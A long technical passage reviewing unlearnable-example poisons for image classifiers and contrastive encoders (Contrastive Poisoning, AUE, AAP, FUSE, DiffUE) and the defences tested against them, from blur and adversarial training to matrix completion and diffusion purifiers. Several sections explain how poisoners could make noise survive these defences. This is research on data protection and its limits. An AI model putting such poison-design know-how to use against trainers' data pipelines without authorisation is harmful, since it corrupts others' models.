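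The program starts with wrong classes that the network easily confuses with the right one, moves on to random classes, and finishes with the classes it ranks as least likely. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 23.7% with the first stage alone, 20.6% with random classes added, and 14.4% with all three stages. On CIFAR-100, BAIT reduced accuracy from 55.7% to 20.8%, so it gives less protection when there are more classes.

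BAIT's noise is class-wise, so it may be vulnerable to Liu, Backes and Zhang's averaging attack. Li and colleagues tested BAIT against image compression and several augmentations, but not against averaging. Clean images in the training set are a more immediate problem for BAIT. With 90% of the data poisoned, the network reached 71.9%, compared with 67.6% when trained on the clean tenth alone, so the poisoned images helped the trainer.

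### When the trainer freezes the early layers

Some trainers keep part of the pretrained network fixed, which saves computation and preserves its general features. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, found that it matters a great deal which part they freeze. They divided ResNet-18 into four blocks and trained on poisoned CIFAR-10:

| Noise | All layers trained from scratch | Last two blocks frozen | First two blocks frozen |
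|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 18.5% | 43.2% | 64.9% |
| Autoregressive | 13.9% | 12.4% | 79.3% |

They attribute this to the early layers filtering out the noise. Natural images have most of their energy in slow variations across the picture, and pretrained early layers respond mainly to those. The tested noise varies over shorter distances. With the early layers frozen, the features of clean and poisoned images had a cosine similarity above 0.98 in the first two blocks, so little of the noise reached the layers that were still learning.

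Contrastive Poisoning also uses high-frequency noise. If this explanation is right, freezing early layers might weaken the attack too, but Wang, Ni and colleagues did not include it in their study.

Their remedy, called Shallow Semantic Camouflage, trains a surrogate network whose early layers must respond to a poisoned picture much as a pretrained reference network responds to the clean one. They compare the two responses using Gram matrices, which record how strongly each pair of channels is active together. The surrogate minimises

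$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(f'(x+\delta),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{Gram}(g'(x+\delta)) - \mathrm{Gram}(g_{\text{ref}}(x))\big\|_F^2$$

where $g'$ and $g_{\text{ref}}$ are the early layers of the surrogate and the reference. The noise update itself lowers only the classification loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$. The noise therefore has to be useful to a network whose early layers behave like those of a pretrained one.

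When models started from ImageNet weights with their early layers frozen, the method reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 65.2% for error-minimising noise and 46.9% for the best earlier method. With CIFAR-100 weights, accuracy under the method was 38.3%, or 47.2% when pretraining had also taught the early layers to classify images. This noise can therefore also be filtered out, though less thoroughly.

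BAIT's 14.4% and this method's 33.0% are not comparable, because Li and colleagues let every layer change in their main tests. This made a large difference for the game-theoretic noise, which left 23.2% accuracy in their tests and 55.3% in Wang, Ni and colleagues' tests. Accuracy under that noise also rose sharply when Li and colleagues froze only the first block.

Both papers studied fine-tuning with labels. Neither tested using SimCLR or BYOL to continue training a pretrained encoder. Such an encoder can already match many views by their content, so pretrained weights might protect it in a similar way. But the contrastive loss rewards different shortcuts, so the supervised results can't show whether they would.

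### When the whole encoder is fixed

A trainer can go further and freeze the entire encoder, fitting only a linear classifier to new labelled images. Lu and colleagues studied this case in their 2024 work on pretrained feature extractors. The encoder is trained on clean data, and the poisoner adds a small number of poisoned images to the new task's labelled set.

This is the opposite of Contrastive Poisoning, where the encoder's training data is poisoned and the labelled images may be clean. With a fixed, clean encoder, all the lost accuracy comes from the classifier, so the trainer can recover it by training a new classifier on clean labelled images.

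The attack also has to work differently, because it can't train the encoder to rely on noise. In one of Lu and colleagues' methods, the poisoner chooses a bad linear classifier, works out which features would make training produce it, and searches for images with those features. They found that the attacks did more harm when the new task used a different kind of data from the encoder's original training set, which is also when people have most reason to use a pretrained encoder.

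### Other tasks, other self-supervised methods and larger datasets

An owner can't know whether a trainer will use the pictures for classification. *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples* (Qu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a noise generator to work across tasks. Each training step makes a trial update to improve the noise against a model for one task, tests the result against a model for a different task, and uses both results for the real update. The training also favours generators that keep working when their weights change slightly.

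They compared the method with three earlier ones on Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes annotated for many vision tasks, and reported larger and more consistent performance losses. A separate model learns each task directly from the poisoned images there. Contrastive Poisoning instead damages one encoder that every later task shares, so the Taskonomy results don't show that the generator would harm such an encoder.

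None of the studies described here tests masked autoencoders or DINO, two other common ways of training image encoders without labels. A masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture. It doesn't match pairs of views, so the shortcut behind Contrastive Poisoning has no direct equivalent. DINO compares views using a momentum encoder, as BYOL does, but it has a different loss and is usually used with vision transformers, so the BYOL results may not apply to it.

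The datasets are also small by current standards. The largest image-text experiment used 82,783 images with about 414,000 captions, whereas OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million pairs, almost a thousand times as many. None of these studies trained an encoder on web-scale data. Error-minimising noise worked better on MS-COCO than on Flickr8k, but this trend can't be extrapolated to web scale because the poisoner controlled every image in those tests.

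## Do heavier augmentation and adversarial training restore the encoder?

A trainer who suspects that images carry poisoning noise can alter them further to try to make that noise ineffective. Adding random noise, blurring the image or covering part of it takes almost no extra computation. Adversarial training, which trains the encoder on deliberately difficult versions of each image, takes much more. Two research groups, in 2022 and 2024, tested these methods with SimCLR on poisoned CIFAR-10. Adversarial training brought accuracy back to around 80% under every poison they tried. The effects of the simpler methods ranged from none to almost full recovery.

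### Why the usual augmentations are not enough

SimCLR randomly crops and recolours every image, which defeats most supervised poisons. Contrastive Poisoning and AUE still work because the poisoner optimises the noise through the same kinds of random changes. If the trainer adds a kind of change that the poisoner didn't optimise for, the noise may stop working.

Stronger versions of the same augmentations are less promising. Wang and colleagues generated AAP poisons for CIFAR-10 using augmentations at 0.4 times their normal strength for contrastive learning, then trained SimCLR with full-strength augmentations. The version with shifted labels still lowered accuracy to 39.1%.

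Blur counts as a new step here because neither He and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues list it among the augmentations they used to make the noise, although SimCLR's original recipe includes it.

### Noise, blur and Cutout against Contrastive Poisoning

He and colleagues added one step at a time to SimCLR's augmentations. Random noise had a standard deviation of 8 or 64 levels, and blur averaged each pixel with its neighbours in a 3-by-3 or 15-by-15 pixel square. Cutout blanked out a 16-by-16 pixel square, a quarter of the image. For comparison, SimCLR reaches 91.8% accuracy on clean data.

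| Added step | Sample-wise poison | Class-wise poison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 68.9% |
| Random noise, 8 levels | 54.1% | 90.3% |
| Random noise, 64 levels | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| Blur, 3 by 3 | 47.8% | 87.9% |
| Blur, 15 by 15 | 59.7% | 62.0% |
| Cutout | 47.7% | 75.0% |

(The undefended class-wise result is 68.0% in the paper's main experiment, so differences of a point mean little.)

Light noise almost completely undoes the class-wise poison. The result is only 1.5 points below clean training, so the noise can't do much harm to the images. But the same noise recovers only 9 of the 47 points lost to the sample-wise poison.

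Heavy noise works better against the sample-wise poison, but at 64 levels a pixel value of 120 typically ends up anywhere between 56 and 184. Both poisons then leave the same accuracy, 73.6%, most likely because the poison hardly matters any more and the damage to the images limits accuracy. Checking this would require training SimCLR on clean images with the same noise, and He and colleagues don't report such a run. The wide blur also damages the images. Its square covers almost half the width of a CIFAR-10 image, and accuracy under the class-wise poison is 7 points higher without it.

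The trainer has to choose a strength that removes the poison but leaves the image usable. This is easy for class-wise noise. Neither tested strength works for sample-wise noise, though an intermediate one might do better than 73.6%.

The chessboard pattern of the class-wise noise helps explain why a small blur works. Suppose the blur gives a pixel a weight of 1/2 and the pixels to its left and right 1/4 each. If the noise alternates between +8 and −8, the noise at a +8 pixel becomes 4 − 2 − 2 = 0. Broad shapes in the picture barely change, because neighbouring pixels there have similar values.

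The effect of random noise of 8 levels is harder to explain, because it shouldn't hide such a pattern. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours can add up 27 values, so the chessboard contributes 8 × 27 = 216, while the random noise contributes about 8 × √27, or 42. At 64 levels, the noise contributes about 333, which is enough to hide the pattern in a single patch. He and colleagues offer no explanation. The ten class patterns may resemble each other, so that telling them apart depends on details fainter than the chessboard. SimCLR also has to use the pictures anyway to distinguish images of the same class, so a slightly less reliable shortcut could be enough to shift training towards the pictures.

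Cutout does little against the sample-wise poison. This fits the argument about unfamiliar changes, because random cropping already removes parts of the image, so the poisoner has in effect optimised against that kind of removal.

These results weaken He and colleagues' advice to use class-wise noise when the trainer's algorithm is unknown. Class-wise noise transfers best between algorithms, but even the mildest processing removes it. They recommended noise generated with BYOL, whereas the undefended score here suggests that they tested the defences on noise from SimCLR. The BYOL noise also looks like a chessboard, so a small blur would probably remove it too.

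### The same steps against AUE and AAP

Wang and colleagues ran similar tests on their own attacks, on ordinary error-maximising noise, and on TUE made with SimCLR. Their blur used a 3 by 3 kernel, and Cutout blanked out an 8 by 8 pixel square, a sixteenth of the image.

| Poison | No defence | Cutout | Random noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUE | 52.4% | 51.8% | 60.5% | 69.1% |
| AAP, shifted labels | 39.1% | 37.9% | 62.4% | 76.7% |
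| AAP, simpler version | 32.3% | 31.8% | 48.0% | 78.9% |
| Error-maximising, shifted labels | 48.4% | 49.2% | 66.4% | 75.5% |
| TUE | 48.1% | 49.6% | 70.0% | 79.3% |

Cutout again has almost no effect. Blur is the best defence against every poison in the table, recovering between 17 and 47 points. It recovers the least against AUE and the most against AAP, which is simpler than AUE and is the strongest of these poisons when no defence is used.

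The two groups' blur results differ for similar poisons. TUE and sample-wise Contrastive Poisoning both lower SimCLR's own loss, yet a 3 by 3 blur recovers 31 points from TUE and only 3 from Contrastive Poisoning. The class structure in TUE's noise may make it easier to blur away, as class-wise noise is. The blurs may also have differed, because neither group reports how much weight the neighbouring pixels get, and the 3 by 3 size doesn't determine it.

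The strength of the random noise is uncertain too. Wang and colleagues give its variance as 8/255. Taken literally, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, that is a standard deviation of about 45 levels, much heavier than He and colleagues' light noise. TUE's 70.0% accuracy would fit that reading, because it lies between the 54.1% and 73.6% reported for sample-wise Contrastive Poisoning with noise of 8 and 64 levels.

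These gains may not all come from a better encoder, because Wang and colleagues trained the probe on poisoned data. Blur may bring clean and poisoned features closer together and so improve the probe more than the encoder.

### Adversarial training

Every clean image lies close to its poisoned version, and adversarial training takes advantage of this. Write $x' = x + \delta$ for the poisoned image. No value in $\delta$ exceeds 8/255, so the clean image $x$ is one of the images within 8/255 of $x'$. For a supervised network it follows that

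$$\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\ \le\ \max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le 8/255}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x'+\eta),y)$$

If the trainer makes the right-hand side small, the network must also do well on the clean image, even though the trainer never had access to that image.

A similar argument applies to an encoder. Suppose no change within the budget moves an image's features by more than 0.15, and the features of two poisoned views are 0.1 apart. The features of the two clean views are then at most 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.4 apart, which for features of length 1 means a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. Such an encoder can't rely much on the noise, because removing the noise barely changes the features. A linear classifier fitted to poisoned features should also work on clean ones.

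In practice the guarantee is weaker, because the trainer can only approximate the worst change and the encoder never becomes perfectly stable. Some augmentations also enlarge the noise. For example, multiplying brightness by 1.2 turns noise of 8 levels into 9.6, which is outside the budget.

Contrastive adversarial training replaces the ordinary training step with a longer one:

1. The program makes two views of an image as usual.
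2. It adds a small change to one view and, staying within the budget, adjusts it over several steps to raise the contrastive loss.
3. It treats the altered view as another positive for the same image, and updates the encoder to bring the image's views together and push other images away.

Step 2 is the poisoner's update with the sign reversed, so the trainer looks for a change that makes views hard to match instead of easy.

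He and colleagues used AdvCL, introduced by Fan and colleagues in 2021 and then the strongest method of this kind. AdvCL adds an extra view that keeps only the fine detail of the image, and a classification task with pseudo-labels, which a program assigns without human help. If the pseudo-labels come from an encoder trained on other, clean images, some of the recovery may be due to those images. He and colleagues say only that they used the default configuration.

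Wang and colleagues also call their method AdvCL but cite an earlier method by Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), which uses adversarial examples as positives, so the two groups may have run different programs. The table compares their results with the best result from noise, blur or Cutout.

| Poison | No defence | Best cheap step | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Poisoning, sample-wise | 44.9% | 73.6% (heavy noise) | 79.3% |
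| Contrastive Poisoning, class-wise | 68.9% | 90.3% (light noise) | 82.3% |
| AUE | 52.4% | 69.1% (blur) | 80.9% |
| AAP, shifted labels | 39.1% | 76.7% (blur) | 78.4% |
| AAP, simpler version | 32.3% | 78.9% (blur) | 77.5% |
| Error-maximising, shifted labels | 48.4% | 75.5% (blur) | 78.8% |
| TUE | 48.1% | 79.3% (blur) | 80.1% |

Adversarial training is the dependable choice for a trainer who doesn't know which poison the images contain. Its seven results all lie between 77.5% and 82.3% accuracy, compared with 32% to 69% without a defense. But a small blur comes within 2 points of adversarial training against TUE and AAP with shifted labels, and beats it against the simpler AAP and class-wise Contrastive Poisoning. Light noise beats it by 8 points against class-wise Contrastive Poisoning.

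### What adversarial training costs

Neither group reports the method's accuracy on unpoisoned data, so the accuracy lost to the method itself can only be estimated indirectly. He and colleagues blame a general trade-off between robustness and accuracy for the remaining gap to 91.8%. Supervised results support this explanation. In *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 and got 94.7% accuracy with standard training and 85.0% with adversarial training. With adversarial training on poisoned images, accuracy was 84.8% under error-minimising noise, 84.6% under Yu's synthetic noise and 83.2% under autoregressive noise. The defence removed almost all of the poison's effect, and the defence itself caused nearly all of the remaining loss in accuracy. The narrow range of the SimCLR results suggests a similar ceiling, perhaps in the low 80s.

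If so, a trainer who used the method as a precaution would lose about 10 points on a clean dataset. On CIFAR-10, that is much less than the 47 points lost to sample-wise Contrastive Poisoning.

Training also takes significantly longer, according to Wang and colleagues, who give no figure. The adjustment in step 2 needs a gradient for every small step, so with five small steps, each update would take roughly six gradient computations instead of one. A SimCLR run that took He and colleagues 8 to 10 hours would then take about 50 to 60.

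### JPEG compression and UEraser

Two other defences, JPEG compression and UEraser, work well in supervised training. JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern, using larger steps for the fine ones. If the step is 50, an amount of 20 becomes 0 and the pattern disappears. UEraser applies strong augmentations, and its most aggressive version chooses the ones that raise the training loss.

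Wang and colleagues tested both with supervised training on CIFAR-10:

| Poison | No defence | JPEG | UEraser | UEraser, most aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUE | 18.9% | 84.9% | 63.2% | 72.8% |
| AAP, shifted labels | 9.2% | 84.3% | 64.7% | 79.5% |
| AAP, simpler version | 29.7% | 84.0% | 81.8% | 85.8% |
| TUE | 10.6% | 82.1% | 92.7% | 93.2% |

These results matter even to a data owner who worries mainly about contrastive training, because worst-case unlearnability depends on the trainer's best option, and a trainer who has labels can also use supervised training. Supervised training with JPEG raises AUE's worst-case accuracy from 58.2% to at least 84.9%, and UEraser raises that of the simpler AAP from 35.5% to at least 85.8%.

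These experiments show very little about training without labels, because Wang and colleagues didn't combine JPEG or UEraser with SimCLR. JPEG removes fine detail, as blur does, so it might help against AUE and AAP. It may not help against sample-wise Contrastive Poisoning, where a small blur gained only 3 points. Converting images to grey, another popular supervised defence, is unlikely to add anything, because contrastive training already includes it.

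### Poisons built to survive processing

A poisoner can respond to a defence by including it when optimising the poison. Noise and blur have simple gradients, so in principle Contrastive Poisoning could optimise through them as it does through a crop. Both He et al. and Wang et al. tested defences on finished poisons, so their results don't cover a poisoner who expects the defence.

Two papers from 2026 pursue this idea for supervised training. Cai and colleagues start from the observation that a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, weakens many poisons. It raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 13.5% to 54.2% under Yu's synthetic noise and from 10.0% to 52.2% under TUE. Their method, FUSE, trains a noise generator while removing a random band of frequencies at each step:

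$$\mathcal{T}(z) = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M \odot \mathcal{F}(z)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ converts the image into frequencies, $M$ sets one band to zero, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ converts the result back. The noise must keep the classification loss low using whichever frequencies remain. Another term rewards noise that spreads its energy over many frequencies. Accuracy under the low-pass filter was then 10.1%, compared with 57.4% when Cai and colleagues left out the random masking. Optimising the noise against a family of filters therefore kept it effective, at least for supervised training.

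FUSE also left accuracy at 10.8% under adversarial training. This is surprising because its noise stays within 8/255. If adversarial training used the same budget and fitted its training images well, the inequality above would guarantee a low loss on the clean versions of those images. A smaller defensive budget or a failed training run could explain the result, which needs independent confirmation.

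*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of noise. The first is error-maximising, stays within 8/255, and is optimised against five checkpoints of a network. The second shifts the red, green and blue values of a whole image by fixed amounts that depend on its class. A ResNet-18 trained with supervision on images carrying both reached 25.0% accuracy with adversarial training, 28.9% with JPEG and 19.6% with UEraser.

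Most of the resistance to adversarial training comes from the colour shift. In a simplified version of the attack, accuracy under adversarial training was 78.9% with the error-maximising part alone and 42.5% with the colour part alone. This agrees with the inequality, because the colour shift doesn't have to stay within 8/255. One of its three limits on visible change is a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, which allows an average change of about 25 levels. The other two may be stricter, but the attack can still change images more than competing poisons can. A trainer who suspects a colour shift can partly undo it by normalising the colours of each image before JPEG compression, which raised accuracy from 28.9% to 68.0%.

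Neither paper reports a test with SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL or SimSiam, and there is reason to doubt that the results would carry over. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, three earlier poisons designed to withstand adversarial training left SimCLR at 86.9% to 88.6% accuracy, even without any defence. The colour shift in the dual-branch attack looks especially vulnerable, because converting images to grey alone raised accuracy under the colour part from 32.4% to 70.9%, and SimCLR already changes colours to stop the encoder from matching views by colour. The error-maximising part is more likely to work, since the similar self-ensemble attack lowered SimCLR's accuracy to 37.3%.

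The closest tests use images paired with text. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the last layers of a pretrained CLIP image encoder on CIFAR-10 with CLIP's contrastive loss. The FUSE poison lowered accuracy from 90.5% to 86.2%, a larger drop than any of the five earlier poisons caused. But CLIP scored 79.2% before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on the poisoned images still raised accuracy by 7 points.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested retrieval on Flickr8k, where the right caption appeared among the top ten for 22.7% of images without poison and 13.9% with the dual-branch noise. They don't describe the model, but the clean score is identical to what Liu, Jia and colleagues got by training CLIP from scratch, so the set-up may be the same. Ordinary error-minimising noise had lowered that score to 13.8%, so the dual-branch noise was no stronger before any defence. With the dual-branch noise, the score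 after JPEG compression was 15.6%, which suggests that most of the noise's effect survives compression in this setting.

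## How does matrix completion remove the poison, and do newer purifiers do better?

Matrix completion fills in the missing numbers of a table from the ones that remain. He and colleagues used it as a defence, deleting a random quarter of each image's pixels and rebuilding them. Against sample-wise Contrastive Poisoning, this recovered more of SimCLR's accuracy than any other defence they tried. Later purifiers use generative models instead. Wang and colleagues tested one of them, AVATAR, with SimCLR, but not on Contrastive Poisoning, so we can't tell from these results which approach is better.

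### A picture as a matrix

One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image is a table, or matrix, of 32 rows and 32 columns. The simplest kind of matrix has rank one, which means that every entry is a number for its row multiplied by a number for its column. This makes a missing entry easy to work out. If one row is 10, 20 and the next starts with 30, the second row is three times the first, so its missing entry is 60.

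Any 32 by 32 matrix $A$ is a sum of rank-one layers:

$$A = \sum_{k=1}^{32} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Here $u_k$ gives the numbers for the rows and $v_k$ the numbers for the columns, both scaled to length 1. The singular value $\sigma_k$ is the strength of layer $k$, and the layers are ordered from strongest to weakest. The rank of the matrix is the number of layers with strength above zero.

In most photographs, a few strong layers hold the broad shapes and many weak ones hold the fine detail. A program can therefore drop the weak layers and leave the picture recognisable.

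### Deleting pixels and rebuilding them

He and colleagues used universal singular value thresholding, which Sourav Chatterjee published in 2015 as a general method for estimating a matrix from incomplete data. Applied to one colour channel, it works as follows:

1. The program deletes each pixel with a probability of 0.25 and writes zero in its place.
2. It splits the result into its 32 layers.
3. It discards the 16 weakest layers.
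4. It adds up the remaining layers and divides by 0.75, the share of pixels that it kept.

The division makes up for the zeros. A pixel value of 120 becomes 160 three quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 120.

This method came from work on adversarial examples. ME-Net, a 2019 defence that Katabi helped to develop, also deleted pixels at random and rebuilt the image by matrix estimation, to stop small changes from fooling a classifier. Hao He and colleagues used this procedure as an augmentation for SimCLR, so the deleted pixels vary during training.

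With matrix completion, SimCLR reached 85.6% accuracy under the sample-wise poison and 88.2% under the class-wise poison, compared with 91.8% on clean data. Matrix completion recovered 41 of the 47 points lost to the sample-wise poison, and beat adversarial training by about 6 points under both poisons. Light random noise did slightly better against the class-wise poison but much worse against the sample-wise one.

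Matrix completion alters the images, and He et al. don't report how much this lowers accuracy on clean data. They tested it in only one setting, SimCLR with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Wang et al. left matrix completion out of their comparison, so it is unclear how well it works against AUE or AAP.

The method needs no clean images, labels or extra gradients, but it does need many matrix decompositions. If the program processes both views of all 50,000 images in 1,000 passes, it decomposes 300 million matrices. This is feasible when the matrices are 32 by 32, but the work grows roughly with the cube of the width, so each channel of a 224 by 224 image would take about 340 times as long.

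### Does low rank explain the recovery?

Simple calculations (not from He and colleagues) suggest that low rank is at best part of the reason matrix completion removes the poison. The idea is that pictures have low rank and noise doesn't, so discarding weak layers removes the noise.

The class-wise noise looks like a chessboard, and a perfect chessboard has rank one. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is

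$$8\,(-1)^{i+j} = 8\cdot(-1)^i\cdot(-1)^j$$

which is a number for the row times a number for the column. Consider a flat grey image in which every pixel is 128. It has a single layer with a singular value of 128 × 32 = 4,096. Adding the chessboard creates one more layer, with a singular value of 8 × 32 = 256. The other 30 layers are empty, so a program that keeps the strongest 16 keeps the whole chessboard. In a real photograph, the program would discard the chessboard only if at least 16 of the picture's own layers were stronger than 256, which would take an unusually busy picture.

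Discarding layers also does little against unstructured noise. If a picture fills exactly 16 layers, the program removes only the noise that lies outside both the row patterns and the column patterns of those layers. Half of the row patterns and half of the column patterns lie outside, so this is a quarter of the noise's energy. Noise with a typical size of 8 levels would shrink to about 7.

The random deletion therefore probably matters more. In the grey image, a pixel that survives becomes 171 after the division and a deleted one becomes 0. The error is either +43 or −128, with a standard deviation of about 74 levels. For a random matrix of width $n$ whose entries have standard deviation $s$, the largest singular value is about

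$$2s\sqrt{n}$$

With $s = 74$ and $n = 32$, that is about 840. The chessboard's 256 is well below this, so the chessboard no longer has its own layer and its pattern mixes with the random errors.

This result depends on which shade counts as zero. If the program subtracts middle grey before deleting pixels, the flat image is almost all zeros, and deletion disturbs little except the chessboard itself:

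| Image | What counts as zero | Disturbance from deletion | Chessboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grey | black | 840 | 256 |
| Flat grey | middle grey | 52 | 256 |
| Pixels typically 60 levels from middle grey | middle grey | 390 | 256 |

He and colleagues don't say whether they set zero at black or middle grey, but their results fit middle grey better. Discarding the weaker half of the layers leaves nearly nine tenths of the energy of random errors, because the stronger layers hold most of it. With black as zero, the rebuilt images would have errors of about 70 levels per pixel. But SimCLR reached only 73.6% accuracy with random noise of 64 levels, and much higher accuracy with matrix completion. With middle grey as zero, the errors would be about 33 levels for a picture like the one in the last row.

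That is between the two strengths of random noise that He and colleagues tried, 8 and 64 levels. Matrix completion may therefore work largely because it disturbs the image by a suitable amount. It also leaves pixels near middle grey almost unchanged, whereas random noise disturbs every pixel equally.

Three more training runs would test this: one that adds random noise of about 33 levels, one that deletes pixels without discarding layers, and one that discards layers without deleting pixels. If the noise run also reached about 85%, the matrix algebra would hardly matter.

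The chessboard's singular value grows with the width of the image, while the disturbance grows only with the square root of the width. At a width of 224, the chessboard would reach about 1,790 and the disturbance in the last row about 1,040. A repeated pattern might therefore survive matrix completion better on ImageNet-sized images, but He and colleagues didn't test the defence on them.

### A poisoner who expects matrix completion

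A poisoner who expected matrix completion could try to optimise the noise through it, as Contrastive Poisoning does with cropping and colour changes.

Random deletion multiplies each pixel by 0 or 1, so its gradient is simple. Because the deletions are random, the poisoner would average the gradient over several draws. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier supervised attack that averages gradients over random augmentations in the same way.

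Discarding layers is harder to optimise through. The gradient contains a factor

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2-\sigma_j^2}$$

for each pair of a kept layer $i$ and a discarded layer $j$. If the weakest kept layer has a singular value of 50 and the strongest discarded one has 30, the factor is 1/1,600. If they have 50 and 49, it is 1/99, about 16 times as large. A tiny change in the image can then swap the two layers, and the gradient becomes unreliable. The poisoner could avoid the problem by computing the rebuilt image exactly but treating the rebuilding step as if it changed nothing when passing the gradient back. People who attack trained models often use this approximation.

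The poisoner could also restrict the noise to patterns that matrix completion tends to keep. One way is to pick a sign for each of the 32 rows and each of the 32 columns, then change every pixel by 8, with the sign given by the product of its row and column signs. Each such pattern has rank one and a singular value of 256, the highest possible within the perturbation budget. There are $2^{63}$ of them, so every image could have its own. An encoder would still have to recognise the pattern after cropping and colour changes, and whether it can would have to be tested.

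Neither He and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report such an experiment, so the 85.6% measures how well matrix completion works against a poisoner who didn't prepare for it.

### Diffusion purifiers

A diffusion model is a network that generates images by removing noise. During training, it learns to remove random noise from clean images in small steps. To clean a poisoned image, a purifier adds enough random noise to hide the poison, then uses the network to remove both.

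For an image $x$ with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, the noisy version is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise increases. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$, the random noise has a standard deviation of about 40 levels, while a perturbation of 8 levels shrinks to 7.6. The broad shapes of the picture are still visible. The network then fills in the fine detail according to what clean pictures usually look like, and clean pictures don't usually contain the poison.

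More random noise hides the poison better but also erases more of the real detail. The network then has to generate replacement detail, which may be wrong.

AVATAR, which Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie introduced in 2023, is a purifier of this type. Wang and colleagues tested it on five poisons with both SimCLR (91.3% clean accuracy) and supervised training (95.5%).

| Poison | SimCLR, no defence | SimCLR, AVATAR | Supervised, no defence | Supervised, AVATAR |
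|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUE | 52.4% | 83.1% | 18.9% | 85.0% |
| AAP, shifted labels | 39.1% | 80.8% | 9.2% | 88.0% |
| AAP, simpler version | 32.3% | 79.9% | 29.7% | 86.6% |
| Error-maximising, shifted labels | 48.4% | 81.1% | 9.5% | 87.7% |
| TUE, made on SimCLR | 48.1% | 83.0% | 10.6% | 83.2% |

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, AVATAR was the best SimCLR defence against each of the five poisons. It beat adversarial training by 2 to 3 points, but accuracy stayed 8 to 11 points below clean training. They don't report AVATAR's accuracy on clean images, so some of that gap may come from detail that the purifier erased.

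In supervised training, JPEG compression worked as well as AVATAR against AUE with far less computation, and the strongest version of UEraser beat AVATAR by 10 points against TUE.

These scores are lower than the 85.6% for matrix completion, but they were measured on different poisons and with a poisoned probe. TUE is the closest of the five poisons to Contrastive Poisoning because it also uses a contrastive loss, and AVATAR's 83.0% on TUE is within 3 points of matrix completion's score. A direct comparison would require running both methods on the same poisoned images with the same probe.

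### How much clean data does a diffusion purifier need?

The purifier needs a diffusion model trained on clean images. If those images came from CIFAR-10, someone already had a large clean dataset and could have trained SimCLR on it directly. Wang and colleagues don't say which images their diffusion model was trained on.

The purifier is more useful if its diffusion model can learn from pictures unlike the poisoned ones. Dolatabadi and colleagues report that AVATAR outperformed adversarial training even when the diffusion model's training data came from a different distribution, though their work concerns attacks on supervised training. A trainer with poisoned holiday photographs could then use a public model of everyday scenes. A suitable model for pathology slides, one of the cases He and colleagues have in mind, would be harder to find. If a hospital poisoned every slide it released and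 few others publish such slides, there may be too few clean examples to train a diffusion model.

Some purifiers learn from the poisoned images themselves. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) uses a network that compresses each picture and then reconstructs it. The compressed version can hold only limited information, so the network has to keep what matters most for the reconstruction. It prioritizes picture content over noise because leaving out noise of 8 levels adds at most 64 to the squared error of each pixel value, while leaving out picture content that varies by 60 levels adds about 3,600.

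Class-wise noise is an exception, because its ten shared patterns take little information to store. The 2024 method handles this by learning a separate description of the noise for each class and subtracting it. This requires labels. It also suits supervised poisons better than sample-wise Contrastive Poisoning, whose noise shares no pattern within a class. Orthogonal projection, which fits a linear classifier to the poisoned images and removes the patterns the classifier relies on, has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues list it as effective against class-wise attacks.

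*BridgePure* (2024) trains a diffusion model on some clean pictures paired with their poisoned versions. The model learns to turn a poisoned picture back into the original, and can then do the same for pictures it has never seen. If the owner used a public protection tool, a trainer can get such pairs by uploading unprotected pictures of the same kind and saving the results. Using a public tool is therefore risky, and an owner can avoid this risk by generating the noise privately.

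### Changes that a diffusion model takes for natural

A purifier makes an image look more like a clean one, so it does little to correct a change that already looks natural. *DiffUE* (Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) used this idea against supervised training.

They start with a diffusion autoencoder, which describes a picture in two parts. A list of 512 numbers records general properties such as lighting and style, and a second code records the local detail. DiffUE changes the 512 numbers and leaves the second code alone. Write $\mathcal{E}$ for the encoder that produces the 512 numbers, $\mathcal{D}$ for the decoder, $x_T$ for the code with the local detail and $g_\theta$ for a classifier. The poisoner solves

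$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|z\|\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x)+z,\;x_T)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

This is ordinary error-minimising noise, except that the change $z$ applies to the image's general properties instead of its pixels. It may slightly shift the lighting or tone.

Meerza and colleagues tested LUE, a diffusion purifier from 2023, on poisoned CIFAR-10 images by training a supervised ResNet-18 on the purified images. For three older poisons that change pixels directly, LUE restored accuracy to between 89.3% and 90.3%. On clean images, accuracy was 95.6% without LUE and 91.2% with it, so LUE removed almost all the harm from the older poisons, and most of the remaining loss came from LUE itself. For images poisoned with DiffUE, LUE raised accuracy only from 10.8% to 34.0%.

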